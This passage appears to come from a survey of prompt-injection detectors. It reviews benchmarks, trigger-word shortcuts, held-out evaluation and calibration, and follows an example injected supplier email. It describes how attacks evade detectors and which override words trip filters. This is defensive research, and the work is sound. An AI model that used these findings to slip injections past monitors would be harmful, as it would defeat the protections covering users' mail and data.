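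Li and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by adding single words to harmless prompts. Adding a word common in attacks raised the rate of wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while technical words of similar length had no such effect. Position can also act as a shortcut. When they gave two harmless questions at once to a model trained to resist injection, it refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, presumably because injections usually come last in its training data.

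In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) created NotInject to measure over-defense in detectors. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant candidates. The language model then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked the results.

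Li and Liu ran several detectors on these 339 sentences and on attacks from two other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard and deepset also flagged 73% and 66% of ordinary harmless prompts, so their results are not mainly due to trigger words. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, which flagged only 14% of the ordinary prompts. When Li and Liu gave it a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, most of its attention went to the word "ignore".

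A detector can also have a low false-positive rate on NotInject because it rarely flags injections. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, flagged 0.3% of the NotInject sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks. The same caution applies to the newer safety classifiers in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), whose false-positive rates on NotInject ranged from 0% to 10.6%. For several of them, the rate rose with the number of trigger words.

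### Training on harmless counterexamples

InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, reduces over-defense by training on additional harmless texts that contain trigger words. These words then predict the label less well, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence.

They trained a DeBERTa classifier on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks. To find its shortcuts, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

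When the researchers restarted training from the beginning, false alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When they only continued training the existing classifier, it still flagged 31.9% of the NotInject sentences.

This test favors the method, because the same language model wrote both the counterexamples and NotInject, using the same prompt. InjecGuard may have learned to recognize that style of harmless sentence. Liu found that PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input in the study, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo. One of them, a message that only confirmed a password change, scored 1.00. If the application stopped whenever the detector raised an alarm, 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks would fail. Removing a bias toward particular words therefore doesn't prevent false alarms on an unfamiliar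 format.

### PIDS-Bench: seven detectors and five stress sets

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured false alarms on a wider range of harmless text. They trained three classifiers on their own data. One applies logistic regression, a simple linear method, to the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other two are fine-tuned versions of the encoders DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two released injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, and two released models that they treat as general safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

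The main collection has 35,000 prompts, including 3,918 for testing, and all paraphrases of a prompt are in the same set. Five further sets test specific weaknesses.

| Stress set | Prompts | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security-related | 1,472 | Harmless prompts only: 872 from public collections and 600 curated ones written for the benchmark |
| Disguised | 405 | Attacks with substituted letters or invisible characters |
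| Balanced types | 2,297 | Six types of attack in more equal numbers, with harmless prompts |
| Specialized domains | 2,000 | Attacks and harmless text from medicine, law, finance and code |
| Changed formats | 1,998 | Attacks and harmless prompts with added padding, an official-looking opening or a data format around them |

The researchers chose the public prompts for their subject matter, such as security or the design of instructions for a model, without looking at any detector's response. Two people labeled a sample of 200 security-related prompts as harmless or not and agreed on 199, so labeling errors can't explain much of the results that follow.

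The results below use a threshold of 0.5. Results for the two fine-tuned classifiers are averages over five training runs with different random starting points.

| Detector | F1 on the main test set | Disguised attacks caught | Public security prompts flagged | Curated security prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 96.5% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 98.8% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
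| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 98.7% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 90.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 32.4% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 48.4% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.988 but blocked about 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, so the F1 did not reflect this problem. False alarms were a bigger problem than missed attacks, since the classifier caught at least 95.8% of each type of attack on the balanced set. However, all three trained classifiers had seen the kinds of disguise used in that set during training, so their results on it don't show how well they would detect new ones.

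ProtectAI v2 flagged far fewer of the public prompts, but it missed 14% of the attacks in the main test set. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 missed more than half. Prompt Guard 2's recall is probably low partly because its scope is narrow.

### Why a different threshold didn't help

Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps for the three classifiers they had trained. They looked for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public security prompts. No threshold met both criteria in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Even a 10% rate is much higher than most companies would accept.

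The classifiers wrongly gave many of these prompts high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the security-related prompts at 0.9 or higher. Raising the threshold enough to let most of them through would also let through too many attacks. Rescaling the scores into better probability estimates didn't help either, because it left their order unchanged.

The logistic regression gives each word its own weight, which shows how that word affects the score. Words that pushed the score toward "attack" included "disregard", "guidelines" and "internal". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the harmless public prompts. One user asked for help writing instructions to protect a legal research tool from manipulation, and the classifier gave the request a score of 0.85. Shire and Kim suspect that DeBERTa and DistilBERT rely on similar words but have not shown it.

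Sentence structure also had an effect. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained instruction-like constructions, such as asking the model to play a character, and 25% of the others.

### Counterexamples worked only on similar prompts

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data and retrained both fine-tuned classifiers.

| Classifier and prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
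| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, curated | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, curated | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The counterexamples almost eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts, which resemble the counterexamples most, but made no real difference to DeBERTa's false alarms on the public prompts. DistilBERT may have improved somewhat on the public prompts, but the change varied too much between training runs to be sure. Varying the number of counterexamples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference.

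This is a reason to doubt that InjecGuard's improvement on NotInject would carry over to real users' prompts. Counterexamples may still be useful, because Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections. A company could do something similar by training on its own harmless mail, including messages that ask clerks to ignore an earlier invoice. It isn't yet known whether this would work better.

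### Legal text, code and changed formats

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a detector processes in use. It caused more false alarms in one of the specialized domains and more missed attacks in another.

| Domain | DistilBERT: harmless text flagged | DistilBERT: attacks caught | Logistic regression: harmless text flagged | Logistic regression: attacks caught |
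| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

Both classifiers flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs, so 25.4% is a rough estimate. DistilBERT also missed more than half of the attacks written in the vocabulary of code. A single F1 score for all four domains would hide DistilBERT's opposite errors on law and code.

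Changing the format of harmless security-related prompts led to even more false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, 80% when they were padded, and 92% when they were given an official-looking opening. Among the released detectors, the rate across all three formats ranged from 22% for Llama Guard 3 to 100% for DeBERTa-PI. These prompts were already difficult, since DeBERTa had flagged 38% of the full security-related set in its original form, so the test does not show that DeBERTa would flag 72% of ordinary JSON.

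### From stress sets to ordinary traffic

The rates on stress sets do not predict how often a detector would raise false alarms in use, because the sets consist of unusual prompts chosen or written to be difficult. The rate in use depends on how common such prompts are. If a share *s* of a company's harmless requests resembled the public security prompts and the rest resembled the main test set, DeBERTa's false-positive rate would be

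*s* × 31.4% + (1 − *s*) × 1.2%

This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% for a finance department where 1% of requests concern security, and about 7% for a software support desk where 20% do. Both estimates assume that a company's mail resembles the benchmark's harmless prompts, which are mostly paraphrases of public instructions and questions written by a language model. Even at the lower rate, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. A company should measure the rate on its own harmless requests and use stress sets to find out which kinds of text cause false alarms.

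### A classifier for email assistants

A general classifier judges only the text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector built specifically for an email assistant. The detector also receives information about what the user asked for.

The detector uses logistic regression to combine four kinds of evidence into one score. A linear classifier scores the words and characters in the text. Rules check for override commands, disguised text and language about using tools. Several other classifiers estimate how far an attack would get, for example whether it would evade the defenses, make the assistant call its email tool, and produce the right recipient and content. Hashmi and colleagues trained these classifiers on LLMail-Inject because that competition recorded how far each attack got. Finally, the detector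 checks whether the email asks for an action that the user didn't request.

For the supplier's email, this last check would show that the clerk asked only for a summary, while the fourth paragraph contains an instruction to send something to a new address. This mismatch is useful evidence even though the paragraph contains no trigger words. But an honest auditor's request for payment records would also conflict with a request for a summary, so the check alone can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate request.

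The researchers set two thresholds. The lower one maximizes F1 on validation data and is meant for sending suspicious emails to a person for review. The strict one keeps false alarms on NotInject low and is meant for blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it. They tested several versions on five collections of both attacks and harmless text, and on a separate collection of 1,272 attacks from NVIDIA.

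| Version | Mean F1 on five collections | NotInject sentences flagged | NVIDIA attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold, without the request check | 0.643 | 27.7% | 100% |
| Strict, text and rules only | 0.281 | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Strict, with attack stages | 0.348 | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| Strict, with the request check but no stages | 0.386 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Strict, with everything | 0.406 | 2.1% | 2.3% |

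The complete strict version did better than the best of five published detectors, which had a mean F1 of 0.216. Most of its advantage over the text-and-rules version came from the request check. Adding the attack stages to that check raised F1 by only 0.02, well within the variation between runs. All the strict versions did badly on NVIDIA's attacks, which cover nine domains and 40 tools. Signals designed around sending email may help little when an attack targets another tool.

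Counterexamples were essential here too. The text classifier flagged 65.2% of held-out NotInject sentences when trained without NotInject examples and 0.6% when trained with them. Adding them lowered its F1 on BIPIA modestly, from 0.770 to 0.730. But the reduction in false alarms may not carry over to other data, because the counterexamples and test sentences came from the same source. The same was true of Shire and Kim's test, where a similar reduction on curated prompts barely carried over to public ones.

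Hashmi and colleagues also used NotInject to set the strict threshold. NotInject consists of short sentences written by a language model, many about technical subjects, and contains no real business mail. The 2.1% false-positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of genuine supplier emails the detector would block. A company would have to run the detector on its own past mail to measure that share, then reset the threshold using the results.

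## How classifiers do on attacks absent from their training data

Most published results for trained classifiers come from tests on attacks that resemble the training data. The same classifiers usually do worse on datasets that played no part in training, and the original result doesn't reliably predict how large the drop will be.

### Why a random split does not test novelty

A developer typically combines several public datasets, shuffles the examples and sets some aside for testing. The classifier has never seen the test examples, but it has seen others from the same datasets, with the same authors, subjects and formatting. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt in one set, which keeps near-copies of training examples out of the test set, but the two sets still share sources.

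Suppose a developer combines four datasets of 1,000 texts each.

| Dataset | Label | Format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email attacks | Attack | Every text starts with "Subject:" |
| Web attacks | Attack | Every text contains HTML tags |
| Chatbot questions | Harmless | Plain sentences |
| Programming questions | Harmless | Every text contains a line of code |

On a random split, a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging every text that starts with "Subject:" or contains HTML tags. It would have learned to tell two datasets apart by their format without learning to detect injection. In the accounts-payable mailbox, it would flag the supplier's email, but also every harmless email with a subject line.

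The developer can expose this shortcut by training on three of the datasets and testing on the fourth. Without the email attacks, nothing in the training data links "Subject:" to attacks, so the classifier learns to rely on HTML tags instead and misses all 1,000 email attacks.

During the work for *Confidently Wrong*, a classifier trained on standalone prompts was run on realistic documents. It flagged nearly every harmless one, because it had learned to recognize unfamiliar kinds of text.

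Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation repeats the hold-out test for every dataset. With *K* datasets *D*₁, …, *D*ₖ, the evaluator trains a classifier *f*₋ᵢ on all of them except *D*ᵢ and computes

resultᵢ = metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

for each *i* in turn. If the metric is accuracy, the result is the recall for a dataset that contains only attacks, and one minus the false-positive rate for a dataset that contains only harmless text. The evaluator can also pool the scores from all the held-out datasets and compute one area under the ROC curve. The method requires *K* training runs, which is cheap for a simple classifier but can be expensive for a large one.

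### Eighteen datasets and four models

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples include jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, and direct and indirect injections. Fomin merged two similar datasets for the evaluation, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can label any example from these eleven correctly just by identifying its dataset.

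The datasets' formats make it easy to recognize which one an example came from. Every example in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same developer instructions. Every example in LLMail-Inject has a labeled subject and body.

Fomin's classifiers are probes, logistic regressions that estimate the probability of an attack from a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. The table compares the areas under the ROC curve from random splits and from leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

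| Language model | Random splits | Whole dataset held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With an area under the ROC curve of 0.996, the classifier ranks a random harmless input as more suspicious than a random attack in about one of every 250 pairs, compared with about one in 11 at 0.912. Fomin reports a gap of 0.080 to 0.165, although the rounded figures give nearly 0.17 for the smallest model.

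Part of the gap may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers to calculate the held-out figure, since a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared a Llama-based classifier trained on the rest of the dataset with one trained on none of it.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset known | Accuracy, dataset held out |
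| --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safe-guard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. The Enron result matters most for an email assistant. The classifier flagged 0.8% of Enron's harmless business emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not.

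The drop occurred on datasets with a single label and also on five that contain both attacks and harmless text, where the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points. The results also depended heavily on the underlying language model. When InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks in tool results, was held out, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

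About 10.5% of the examples, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so holding out a dataset still left some of its examples in the training data. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

Fomin also compared the Llama-based classifier with Prompt Guard 2. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier caught 20.5% of indirect injections in held-out datasets and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. Some of these attacks may have been in Prompt Guard 2's unpublished training data.

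### Measuring dataset shortcuts

To see what the classifiers had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features. For any given text, most of these features are zero. Ideally, each one corresponds to a single concept, such as role-play or encoded text. A classifier trained on these features to identify which dataset a text came from was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the study's baseline.

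The attack classifier gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained it without each dataset *i* in turn, which gave new weights *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, and defined the feature's retention as

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier is trained on all the datasets, 1.9 when Mosscap is left out and 0.3 when LLMail-Inject is left out. If leaving out any other dataset doesn't lower the weight further, the feature's retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, which means that nearly all of its weight depended on LLMail-Inject. Retention is close to 1 if leaving out any single dataset barely changes the weight, and negative if leaving one out reverses the feature's effect.

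Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The cut-off makes a big difference, since the share for Llama would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more common in attacks than in harmless text, so a developer who checked only that difference would have kept them.

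A feature with low retention may still be useful, because retention doesn't distinguish a quirk of formatting from a real attack technique that only one dataset covers. For example, if only one dataset contains attacks hidden in code, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed from training.

These shortcut features do not explain the gap by themselves. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama-based classifier, the area under the curve changed by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

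### Standard fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods that researchers use to make classifiers work on unfamiliar data. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma.

| Method | Change in held-out result (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Penalize activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
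| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless text within datasets | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second method removes directions (weighted combinations of activations) that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The activations that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one also damages the other. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings might help somewhat.

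*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that monitor AgentDojo's simulated agents. In the usual training data, attacks occur at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, with no text or activations, had an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.98. When trained on two applications and tested on two others, it still reached 0.91 to 0.96. Holding out applications did not reveal this shortcut because every application shared it.

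They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in the same conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. They also added attacks without that formatting, so that the classifier couldn't rely on the formatting alone. The figures below are medians over six models, all with the same type of classifier and its default threshold.

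| Test case | Known applications: before | After | New applications: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same moment, no injection: flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting: flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Attack without the formatting: caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

Unlike the ones Shire and Kim tried, these counterexamples also reduced false alarms in unfamiliar applications. But all the applications come from the same simulator, and the harmless notices in the tests are formatted like those in training. Because recall was lower in new applications, a company would also have to reset the threshold. The approach requires knowing what the shortcut is, which Fomin's general methods did not.

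### Holding out attack types and auditing training data

An evaluator can hold out a whole type of attack instead of a single dataset. When Fomin removed all three indirect-injection datasets from training, accuracy on them was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when only one was removed. Training on the other two apparently helped little with the third. Accuracy on LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also removed. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets were removed instead of one, because the two resemble each other.

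Testing a classifier on attack types left out of its training data can also be an easy test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data, with no false alarms. However, all four families try to extract the developer's instructions, and the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from a random split of one pool. A classifier that had learned what those harmless prompts look like could get the same result by flagging everything else.

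For released detectors, researchers can sometimes check the training data. Liu found that PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA's test half, none of which appeared verbatim in its training data. It caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, so the BIPIA result is weak evidence that PIGuard can detect unfamiliar attacks.

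PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu put all 62 into the results of a simulated shopping tool. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so having trained on an attack didn't help when the text around it was unfamiliar.

Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks in the study, was trained on injections in documents and tool results. Liu found no verbatim copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets he checked. A detector trained on business mail containing other attacks may therefore be more useful for the supplier's email than one trained on that email's command as a chatbot prompt.

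### When a detector is sure of a wrong answer

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the inputs are attacks, so that 90% of the inputs scored 0.9 are attacks. *Confidently Wrong* examines what happens to the scores when the attacks change. It sets a threshold for each of three released detectors so that each flags 1% of harmless standalone prompts, and keeps those thresholds for the other tests.

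| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Changes of task in documents missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |

The changes of task were instructions such as answering in another language or in emoji. A fifth test, on NotInject, contained no attacks.

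The study defines severity as the average confidence that a missed attack is harmless. If *M* is the set of missed attacks and *p*ᵢ is the score of attack *i*, then

*S* = (1 / |*M*|) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ), summed over the attacks in *M*

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, while the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. Much of this consistency comes from the definition of severity, because a missed attack must score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, for example, severity cannot be lower than 0.996. But the missed attacks also scored well below the threshold. Their average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, which is 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold.

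Human review of uncertain cases doesn't catch attacks that the detector scores low. Suppose a company blocks emails that score above 0.8, delivers those below 0.2 and sends the rest to an analyst. If the supplier's email scores 0.003, it reaches the assistant without review because a score that low indicates a clearly safe email.

Lowering the score threshold for review would not help much, because harmless documents often scored as high as the attacks. This is an inference from the scores, since the study did not simulate a review process. For attacks that changed the task, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. At 0.42, an analyst who worked down from the highest score would tend to see harmless documents first. When the thresholds were reset to flag 1% of harmless documents, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of these attacks. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring emails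 would find some of the missed attacks.

The missed attacks could also do damage. Of 210 indirect injections run against two small open models, 41% succeeded against one and 43% against the other. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. A separate test with a language model as the detector produced equally confident misses.

### Why a calibration score can look good

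The usual measure of calibration sorts inputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of attacks:

pooled error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |average score in bin *b* − share of attacks in bin *b*|

where *n*_b is the number of inputs in the bin and *N* is the total. If *m* attacks score close to 0, they add at most about *m* / *N* to the error, which is tiny when attacks are rare.

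On the scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of 0.062. This is only slightly lower than the error of a detector that scored every input 0, which would be 60 / 838 = 0.072 because the test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents.

On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907. This is one minus their average score, so the attacks scored about 0.09 on average. The detector's threshold was so low that it still caught 78% of them, so the error should not be read as a 91% miss rate.

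### A different winner on each test set

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, compares several types of classifier on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The researchers trained the classifiers on only 694 prompts from three datasets and chose thresholds on validation data from the same sources. Without changing the classifiers or thresholds, they then ran three other test sets: one that combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions, one that combines injections with the harmless NotInject sentences, and the Qualifire injection dataset.

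The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, over three splits of the training sources.

| Classifier | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Embeddings and rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
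| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The simplest classifier performed worst on familiar sources and best on the set with NotInject. The researchers attribute the latter result to distinctive words in that set's attacks, and the classifier did badly on the harmful requests, so the result does not show that it is more robust.

Results were worse at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa's recall was 74% on familiar sources, 34% on harmful requests, 35% on the set with NotInject and 10% on Qualifire. LLM Guard, whose classifier is ProtectAI v2, was also inconsistent, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 on Qualifire, close to the best, but 0.45 on the set with NotInject.

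The low recall at strict thresholds must mean that too many harmless prompts scored higher than the attacks. The researchers suspect poor calibration, but that is unlikely to be the reason. They read these recalls from each test set's ROC curve, which recalibration would not change because it keeps the scores in the same order. The small training set may be partly responsible, and a larger one might change which classifier performs best.

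### One threshold for 16 benchmarks

One possible remedy is to train on more sources, and *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports strong results for Gate, a detector trained this way. Both authors list addresses at Constellation Network, and the report evaluates the developer's own product. They tested Gate on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks and used a single threshold throughout, so they could not choose a flattering threshold for each benchmark.

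With false positives limited to 1%, Gate had a recall of 95.4%, a precision of 99.6% and an F1 of 97.4%. About 73% of the examples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%. Results varied by benchmark. Gate caught 96.9% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject and flagged 2.7% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, but its F1 was 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ilion-bench, which contains role-playing scenarios.

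These figures come from random splits of the 16 benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa also held out each benchmark in turn, but they use that test as a diagnostic, not for the main result. In that test, the result on ilion-bench was well below the average. They add that the product customers receive was trained on additional internal data and may perform differently.

Gate's pooled calibration error was 0.008. Most of the examples in this test are attacks, so missed attacks would affect the error much more than in *Confidently Wrong*. The low error is therefore good evidence that Gate is well calibrated on these 16 benchmarks, but not that it would be on mail from a new source.

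### What each study counts as unseen

| Study | New in the test | Already familiar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fomin | A whole dataset | The other datasets, some with similar attacks |
| *Confidently Wrong* | The type of attack and where it appears | Harmless prompts used to set the threshold; the detectors' training data is partly unknown |
| *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* | Three test sets from other sources | Three training datasets |
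| Goehausen and Sousa | Individual examples | Other examples from the same benchmarks |

The studies use the deepset collection differently. The regime study and Gate both include it in their training data, *Confidently Wrong* takes its threshold from it, and Fomin's test includes it among the held-out datasets.

Gate's strong results do not contradict Fomin's, because Fomin's classifiers also looked excellent on random splits and the problem appeared only in the hold-out test. A fairer comparison would use Gate's results with each benchmark held out of training.

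The studies that tested classifiers on new sources all found that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. A single threshold worked for most of Gate's benchmarks, but the detector had trained on all of them.

Some findings conflict. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 99% of jailbreaks in *Confidently Wrong* but only 48.5% in Fomin's comparison. *Confidently Wrong* used a threshold of 0.004, at which the detector also flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in the same dataset. Fomin's false-positive rate was 0.4%, and the datasets also differed.

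The studies also differ in what they count as an attack. *Confidently Wrong* left out BIPIA's harmless-looking requests, such as one to recommend a book, because a detector might be right to ignore them. Liu kept unrelated tasks of this kind and found that no detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. Either approach is defensible, but the choice can change a detector's measured recall considerably.

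None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a new attack construction. A new dataset can differ in format, subject, authors and attacks at once, so a drop in recall does not show which change caused it. A company could separate some of these effects by inserting known attacks into its own past emails, then testing unfamiliar attacks in the same emails. If recall were low for both, the detector would be having trouble with the company's mail, but if it were low only for the unfamiliar attacks, the attacks would be the problem. This test would still use attacks fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could revise them after seeing what the detector blocks.

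## Using a language model as the detector

A classifier learns from examples of attacks, so it often misses attacks that look different. A general-purpose language model can already follow instructions in many wordings, languages and formats, which may help it detect injections unlike any in a classifier's training data. Developers can ask the model whether a text contains an injection, check whether the text distracts it from a simple task, or measure its internal activity as it processes the text.

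### Asking a model to judge the text

A model judge is a language model that classifies text according to written instructions, which the developer can change without retraining the model. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that screens messages to public service chatbots in Singapore.

The instructions tell the judge to set aside any fictional, academic or technical framing and classify the underlying request, for example as an ordinary workflow command, a request for safety information or an attempt to bypass the chatbot's rules. The judge also rates the potential harm, critiques its first answer, and gives a final verdict with low, medium or high confidence. Software converts the verdict and confidence level into one of six scores from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack).

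The test set has 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote and revised against the chatbots. The attacks include jailbreaks and injections. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
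| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.6% | 32.1% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 88.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 82.1% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 79.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 83.0% | 89.8% | 1.9% | 2.67 |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 97.7% | 0.4% | 4.04 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3% | 83.5% | 3.6% | 5.88 |

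The judges did far better than the two encoder-based classifiers, and somewhat better than gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy. They were also much slower. Singapore's chatbots use Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the faster judges. The paper's figures for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails probably contain an error, because they imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and only 59 of the 159 attacks.

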